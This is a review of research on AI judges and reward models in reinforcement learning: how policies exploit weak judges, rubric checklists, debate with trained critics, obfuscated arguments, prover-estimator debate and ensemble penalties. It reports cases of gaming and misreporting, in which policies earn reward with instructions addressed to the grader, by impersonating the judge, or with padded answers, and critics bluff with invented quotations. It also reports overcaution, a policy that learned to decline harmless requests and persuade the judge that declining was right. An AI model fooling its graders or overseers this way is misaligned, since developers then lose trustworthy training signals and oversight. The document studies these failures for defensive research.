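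Within each model family, the larger judge also moved less far. But size is a poor guide when comparing families. Against the smaller policy, judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters moved 37% of the way (Qwen), 67% (Llama) and 85% (OLMo-2).

How soon a policy exploits its judge may instead depend on the gap in ability between them, a view Wang attributes to Kenton and colleagues, among others. Wang tested this by comparing a 0.5B policy under a 3B judge with a 1.5B policy under a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the greater advantage over its policy, so on that view it should have resisted exploitation for at least as long. Instead, its false positive rate rose halfway to 1 about 3.5 times sooner.

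That comparison is evidence against the gap theory, but twelve combinations are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less able than the policy, because only one judge was smaller than its policy, and the two were about equally good at math. Developers will be relying on such weaker judges if they use today's models to oversee much stronger ones.

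Wang's judges also had to answer yes or no at once, without working through the problem. This takes little compute, but a developer who wanted the most careful verdict would let the judges reason first.

### Which mistakes a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which ones a policy would discover. They studied a cruder mistake than Wang did, in which the judge accepts a response that makes no real attempt at the problem, such as random characters, a bare claim to be correct or an instruction addressed to the grader. Their judges could see the correct answer, but some still accepted such responses.

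A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply these two rates and call the result the trick's "exposure". Their policy wrote 256 responses per training step. If 2% of them used a trick that the judge accepted 60% of the time, training would reward the trick about three times per step. If 0.5% used a trick that the judge accepted 90% of the time, training would reward it only about once per step. The policy should therefore learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

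On its own, the 1.5B policy gave only 19 answers out of 174,760 that fell into any of the 14 categories the researchers looked for, so they planted examples in its fine-tuning data. Each category made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, depending on the run. They then trained the policy for 300 steps against one of seven judges. A category counted as exploited when the share of test answers that fell into it, were wrong and still passed the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

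Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the trick with the highest false positive rate in only six, and the trick the policy produced most often in two. Lyu and colleagues then ran six tests with only two planted tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

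False positive rates still separated the tricks that the policy exploited from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.937, against 0.974 for exposure. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was much less informative about whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a version of another with extra training in checking math, was 97.9% accurate, against 93.3% for the original. But policies exploited the version with extra training in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

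Wang's finding that better judges are harder to exploit is compatible with this. His policies fooled judges with ordinary-looking solutions, so a judge's record on ordinary solutions was relevant. But testing a judge on normal answers doesn't show how it will treat random characters.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of responses to these problems, so an accepted trick scored far above its group's average and GRPO reinforced it strongly. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the reinforcement was about 2.6 times smaller. Training favors tricks most strongly on hard problems, where a policy has few honest ways to earn reward and developers may most want an AI judge's help.

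When the researchers added a rule that rejected the trick a policy had exploited first, the policy started exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In some runs without such a rule, the policy switched to a second trick that the judge accepted more often. Exposure at the start of training predicts only which trick comes first, so a developer would have to measure it again as the policy changes.

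The main limitation is that the researchers planted the tricks. In three control runs without planted examples, the policy exploited none. The study therefore shows which trick a policy will probably exploit if it already produces several, but not how often ordinary training data would teach it any. Newer judges also accept these tricks less often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B regularly accepted only one of the 14, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them more than 1.5% of the time.

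Any imperfect policy produces fluent wrong solutions on its own. Wang's larger policy wrote 64 answers per step, and about half were wrong at first. If the 7B judge accepted 22% of those, about seven wrong answers passed at every step from the beginning. They didn't share one simple pattern, so a rule couldn't remove them the way it could remove a stock phrase.

### Judges that reason before they score

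Many current models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a judge harder to exploit on general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay.

The researchers used a large AI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality in place of an answer key. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to write out reasoning like the large model's before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges and had the large model score their answers to 1,000 new requests.

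The small judges agreed with the large one to about the same degree on a fixed set of answers, but training against them produced very different results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with large judge | Did policies end with high scores from the large judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, immediate score, with written criteria | 89.7 | No |
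| 4B, reasoning learned from large judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned from large judge | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by trial and error | 86.0 | No |

Most policies trained against judges that scored immediately eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the large model fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. The 4B reasoning judge produced much better results than the 14B judge, although it agreed with the large model slightly less, so agreement on a fixed set of answers seems a poor way to choose a judge for training.

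Liu and colleagues read the answers of one policy whose results had looked like a success for reasoning judges. The policy, an 8B Llama model, had learned to decline harmless requests and add text that persuaded the judge that declining was the right response. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. The large model still gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers made several changes to its instructions to counter the trick.

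The trick also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard is a popular benchmark in which an AI model compares a policy's answers with a standard model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, used a related strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, nearly the same as OpenAI's o3.

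The experiment therefore shows that policies trained against reasoning judges can satisfy a larger AI model. It doesn't show that reasoning judges protect true quality, because the small judges may have picked up the large model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. That would explain why tricks that worked on the small judges also worked on the large one, and why reasoning learned by trial and error didn't have the same effect. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

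The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up, apparently when the policies learned an effective strategy. A developer who tested a reasoning judge for only 500 steps might have concluded that it was safe. Reading a sample of answers immediately revealed the problem, which both AI judges and a standard benchmark missed.

### Checklists that reward saying more

Some developers break a vague question such as "Is this a good medical answer?" into a checklist of smaller ones. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and third, its reward is 0.7. Checklists are meant to make outputs easier to judge, since each verdict is easier to make than an overall rating.

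In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). To check the judges' verdicts, they had three leading models from different companies apply the same checklists to the same answers.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items the policy had just started to receive credit for and calculated what share all three checking models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's new credit was undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern under the weak judge in medicine.

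The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, an item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

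Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They gave the policy the checklist and had it write answers, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the checking models' scores peaked, while the training reward continued to rise. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but only if the checklist itself describes quality well.

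The checklists themselves were also flawed, because answers could do better on them and still be judged worse overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

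The likely reason is that the checklists mostly reward answers for including things. Items that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify a claim, or that penalize unwanted content, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

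A doctor writing such a checklist can list the facts a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might include. The items that are easiest to write and check therefore get most of the weight. The effect is the same as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's school bonus.

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the checklists' weights and the drop in quality as a correlation. They didn't do the natural test, which would be to train a policy on a checklist with more weight on errors. They also ran each experiment only once, and their evidence that quality fell comes from AI models, not doctors or scientists. Still, the two sets of preferences came from the same models looking at the same answers, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain why the two sets disagreed.

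### When nobody has an answer key

The cleanest of these measurements come from math problems and small policies. For the largest models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, but this is a reviewer's impression.

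On open-ended work, it is hard even to measure how good an AI judge is before training. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience score 135 proposals written by an AI model, and treated the researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

The first difficulty was that, before discussing the proposals, two researchers preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, revise their scores and state their confidence. When a researcher reported strong confidence after a discussion, researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the preference 68% of the time. At lower levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was no better than chance.

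This is evidence that confident verdicts can be more reliable, at least when people have had to defend them. But only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met the standard. Strong confidence before discussion was less useful, with 59% agreement.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the researcher's scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would choose correctly on 77% of them. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. These were also the pairs on which people found it easiest to choose, so we can't tell from this test how the models would do on the rest.

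A reader commenting on *TASTE* argues that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and says that Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's accuracy did rise with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but more effort did not consistently help the other models.

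Some of the models' mistakes were systematic, so a policy can learn to trigger them. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, though averaging over both orders can correct for this.

Another bias was harder to remove. The models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question it was meant to answer, even though their instructions included the researchers' scoring guide, which told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 points.

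Nobody has trained a policy against these judges, but the bias suggests that such a policy might learn to raise its score by repeating the question's terms and addressing each part in turn, whether or not the proposed research was worth doing. Detecting this would require experienced researchers, who would need to discuss the proposals before their verdicts were of much use.

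## Does an opposing critic keep the judge accurate?

An AI judge that accepts a wrong answer might reject it if another model pointed out the mistake. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, training a critic alongside the policy kept the judge reliable for much longer and made the policy slightly more accurate. This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. The critic also has to find the flaw, which may be impossible in a long argument.

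### Debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. In a simple version, a "proposer" answers a question, a "critic" attacks the answer, and a judge weaker than either decides whether the answer is right. The proposer earns reward when the judge accepts the answer, and the critic when the judge rejects it.

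After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critic is there only to make the training scores more accurate, so they don't mind if it lies. They compare it to a defense attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. Unlike the sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game, the critic doesn't write wrong solutions of its own.

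Early experiments on whether debate helps a judge had mixed results. In many of them, the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so part of it came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports success in training the debaters themselves, after an earlier attempt had failed. But the researchers assigned each debater a side, and half the time it was the wrong one. They measured whether the judge picked the right side, which doesn't show whether a policy trained this way learns to give better answers.

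### A critic that learns with the proposer

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition math, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass the older one that oversees it.

One model played both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each. It could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor its opponent saw that reasoning. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In this training, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

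They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. Then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

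Here is an invented example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 6 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 | 24 | 75% | 0.33 |

The late judge still looks fairly accurate because most answers are right and it accepts nearly everything. Its MCC falls by more than half because it has almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

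In the real experiment without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy leveled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points).

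The difference in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also did only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run.

Accuracy that lasts through training matters more than peak accuracy, because finding the peak requires an answer key. A developer without one could easily train past the peak and end up with a policy whose accuracy is well below 72.6%.

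Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Although its weights never changed, the judge checked these answers more superficially, and its written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

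Kenton and colleagues also tried to make solutions easier to judge without a critic. They told the proposer to write short numbered steps so the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training against the judge, then fell faster. They suspect that the required format took effort away from the math. In another test, the judge was asked to choose the better of two solutions. The policy exploited the judge even sooner, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

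### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can learn to fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues got their main results by asking for critiques of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalizing longer ones. They think debate training without some such restriction will usually produce a critic that exploits the judge. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

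Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. Its usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely conceded, because doing so earned it less reward. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real or could be complex.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic often bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. Letting the proposer reply greatly improved the policy's accuracy, bringing it close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

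Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training. Wells and colleagues used a less capable policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on an easier set of problems. The policy could already solve most of them, and the judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the problems harder. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained still had plenty to learn about both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

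This difference could explain the results. If most solutions are right, a critic finds few real errors to report, and spurious objections may be its best way to win. But the experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge at first accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 75 of its verdicts are correct. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 30% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, and about 46 of its verdicts are correct. The gap between the two acceptance rates has narrowed from 40 points to 25, which slows learning, but training still favors right answers.

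A developer who wants only the proposer might accept this, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who planned to use the same judge and critic after training to decide which answers to trust.

### What makes a critique useful

Training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same issue with best-of-n selection instead. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The researchers could calculate from these which solutions would win if the proposer, the critic or both kept only the texts that helped them most.

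On coding problems, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. When the judge also read one ordinary critique of each solution, accuracy rose. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten made no measurable difference, so it isn't clear that the critic needs training.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic worked no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because selecting among 20 finished solutions applies much less pressure than a long training run, in which a policy has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's estimates were also too noisy to show a small benefit from better critiques.

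Its critics were also handicapped because they couldn't reason privately. They would often announce several flaws, realize they were mistaken, and only then find a real one, by which point the judge had good reason to distrust them.

Without training any model, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique improves a judge's verdicts. The proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic using the same model could agree or disagree. The researchers compared this setup with a proposer arguing alone, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones, and read a sample of verdicts to see how often the judge did its own checking.

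| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in points | Correct verdicts with own checking, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
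| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first result is a range because it depended on the judge's prompt, and the last two are too small to distinguish from no effect. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check its claims rather than just summarize them. Being better at solving the problems isn't enough. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and its judge solved 59%, but the larger model was no better at recognizing wrong solutions.

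Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from five pairs which one matters more. A developer could test both in advance on problems with known answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further exchanges hardly changed the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues note that these exchanges might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

### Flaws that neither side can find

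A competition math solution is short enough that a capable critic can often find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on harder questions, and in *Debate update* (2020) they described a serious obstacle, the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither side can find it.

Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number has factors, but there is no known fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range is empty. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. If they guess, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones and claims that each of those is empty too. If only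 one range at each level contains a factor, a debater who guesses will pick the right range three times in a row in only one debate out of 1,000.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by their physics debates, where dishonest arguments had no such giveaway.

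To build such an argument, a debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. They don't need to know which assumptions are false, so the other side can't catch them hiding the flaw.

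Honest arguments can be just as long. When the researchers had expanded less than half of two honest arguments from the physics debates, each already contained about 30 claims. Where the two sides finally disagreed, one might call a claim nearly certain and the other 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

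### Estimating the chance of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one claim and labels its estimate too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover receives a small initial reward that depends on the probability the estimator gives its answer. After that, it gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

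A simplified debate with one round and no initial reward shows why this helps. A dishonest prover makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator reports that one claim is false and gives each of the ten a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says 90% is too low, it gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. The claim is true nine times in ten, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero, so the prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

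Now suppose all ten claims are true and the estimator dishonestly gives the same probabilities. The prover can pick any claim, say that the estimate is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. The prover therefore gains by being honest, but only slightly. With 1,000 claims, the estimator could say that each is 99.9% likely to be true, and the honest prover would gain only 0.001.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a worthwhile reward for honesty only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small errors about individual claims can't greatly change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. In their example, two-thirds of studies found a drug effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is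 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being overturned, even if the errors are related.

A proof in which every step must be right is much less stable, because ρ equals the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 5% chance of error in each, the chance that the proof fails is about 64% if the errors are independent, and could be as high as 100% if they are not.

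The paper's main theorem has two parts. First, if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim in it, its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of breakdown. With two levels, that minimum is 1/64 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000 when ρ is 10. The researchers corrected the theorem's definition of stability in July 2026. The second part doesn't require stability. For any prover strategy that usually gives wrong answers, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to zero.

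That estimator might take a lot of computation to run. The theorem's upper bound on the estimator's size grows about eightfold with each additional claim per level, so the method needs arguments with few claims per level. The proof also builds the estimator using the true answers, which nobody can do in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator to debate reading-comprehension questions. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger commercial model judged the final claims. The models learned almost nothing. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behavior hardly changed. In a sample debate with a 3B model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and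 the estimates were all near 50%.

Guan and Hou blame their results on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. But they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as likely causes, and they say their results don't refute the protocol. They didn't measure obfuscation. The theory assumes that the prover can break a question into relevant parts, so results from a prover that can't are little evidence about the theory.

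### Right answers that are hard to defend

For some correct answers, the prover can't find a stable argument. Under the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it then loses despite being right, because the judge can't distinguish its argument from a false one of the same kind. The prover needs only one stable argument, so training should encourage it to look for one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

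Other right answers may have no argument that a person could check in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write an argument a layperson could verify. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on experience with many similar cases. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person could check may be too long for an AI to write, even when the version another AI could check is short.

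In training, a right answer that the policy can't defend gets little reward, so the policy may learn to give a different answer that it can defend. A competition math problem has only one right answer, so any other answer is wrong and gives the critic a real error to find. But on an open-ended question, such as how to plan a research project, a conventional plan and an unusual one may both be sound, and a critic will probably find more objections to the unusual plan, even if it is better. Kenton and colleagues call their protocol conservative because the proposer has to present an overwhelmingly convincing solution from the start.

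None of these studies measures whether a critic pushes the proposer toward answers that are easy to defend. Elasky and colleagues' judges didn't reject more right answers after reading critiques, which is mildly reassuring. But those critics were free to agree and weren't rewarded for winning, whereas the trained critic at Google DeepMind learned to object to almost everything. Accuracy with debate stopped 2.6 points short of the level reached by training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues don't know why, but right answers that were hard to defend might account for part of the gap.

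Programming problems would allow a direct test, because many have a simple, slow solution and a fast one that is harder to explain. A computer can check that both work and measure their speed. Researchers could train one policy against a judge alone and another against a judge and a critic, then count how often each writes the fast solution. If the policy trained with a critic solved as many problems but wrote fewer fast solutions, the critic would be making answers easier to defend but lower in quality.

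## Do penalties for uncertain rewards protect quality or reward caution?

A developer can also penalize outputs on which a group of reward models disagree. In most experiments this reduces reward hacking, although simply averaging the models' scores often does nearly as well. But the penalty can remove good outputs, and researchers know very little about how many.

### Several scores for one answer

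The reward models in such a group often differ only by chance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on identical data, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. All five models should score an answer similarly if the data clearly favor it. When the data contain little evidence about an answer, chance has more influence and the scores spread out, so the spread gives an estimate of uncertainty.

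Identical reward models can give the same answer widely different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten identical reward models and compared their scores, on a scale from 1 to 20, for the better answer in each pair of a standard benchmark. The median variance was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the type of question, which is a standard deviation of about 2 points.

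Much of this variance is unrelated to quality, because one model can score every answer to a question two points higher than another does and still make the same predictions. Banerjee and colleagues cancelled these offsets by measuring the gap between the scores of the better and worse answers, and the average variance fell to 2.37 for ordinary chat and 0.09 for reasoning questions.

Offsets matter when a developer combines scores from several models. If one model scores everything low, a rule that takes the lowest score will just use that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero, which gives all the models roughly the same zero point.

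### Three rules from one formula

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores into one reward. The simplest takes the mean. A stricter rule takes the minimum, so a low score from any one model gives the answer a low reward. A compromise subtracts a constant, λ, times the variance from the mean.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who wants the answer to look bad and can make low scores more probable than the reward models suggest, but has to pay for doing so. Let p be the distribution of the models' scores r. The adversary replaces it with a distribution q that minimizes

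E_q[r] + β × KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q[r] is the average score under q, and KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q departs from p. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each score by e^(−r/β) and rescaling, which shifts weight toward low scores. With this choice the KL term equals −E_q[r] − β log E[e^(−r/β)], so the average score cancels and leaves

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the ordinary average over the models' scores. If β is very large, any change costs the adversary too much, and the effective reward is the mean. If β is close to zero, changes are almost free, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the effective reward is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly mean − variance/(2β), which is the compromise rule with λ = 1/(2β).

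Suppose ten models score two answers. All ten give answer A a 1. Eight give answer B a 2 and two give it −1, so B has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 1.6 (dividing by nine instead of ten, the usual correction for a small sample).

| β | Answer A | Answer B, normal formula | Answer B, exact formula | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | −1.8 | −0.60 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.43 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | B |
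| Very large | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | B |

The winner changes at β = 2 under the normal formula and at about 2.2 under the exact one. At β = 0.25, the normal formula gives B −1.8, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the normal formula as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

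The penalty is the same whatever the reason for the two low scores. B might be a bad answer that eight models overrated, or an unusual good answer that two models underrated. Suppose B is really worth 2 if the eight are right and −1 if the two are right. B then has the higher expected value whenever the eight have more than a two-in-three chance of being right. Treating the models as equal votes puts that chance at 80%, so a developer who rejects B at β = 1 must think that such answers are bad more than 20% of the time. That may well be true after a long training run, because training favors whatever the models overrate. There is less reason to believe it about the first outputs of an untrained policy.

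Pessimism is also the developer's choice, because the mathematics allows the opposite. Hahami and colleagues give a second derivation, with no adversary, in which the signs flip and uncertainty raises the score. B would then get 1.79 at β = 1. They prefer the pessimistic version because they want to prevent reward hacking.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two needn't match. Under that default, a developer who weakens the KL penalty to let the policy change more also makes the penalty for disagreement harsher. The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves each model's rankings unchanged, but it doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. In the example with β = 4, B would lose its lead and tie with A.

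### How much pessimism adds to averaging

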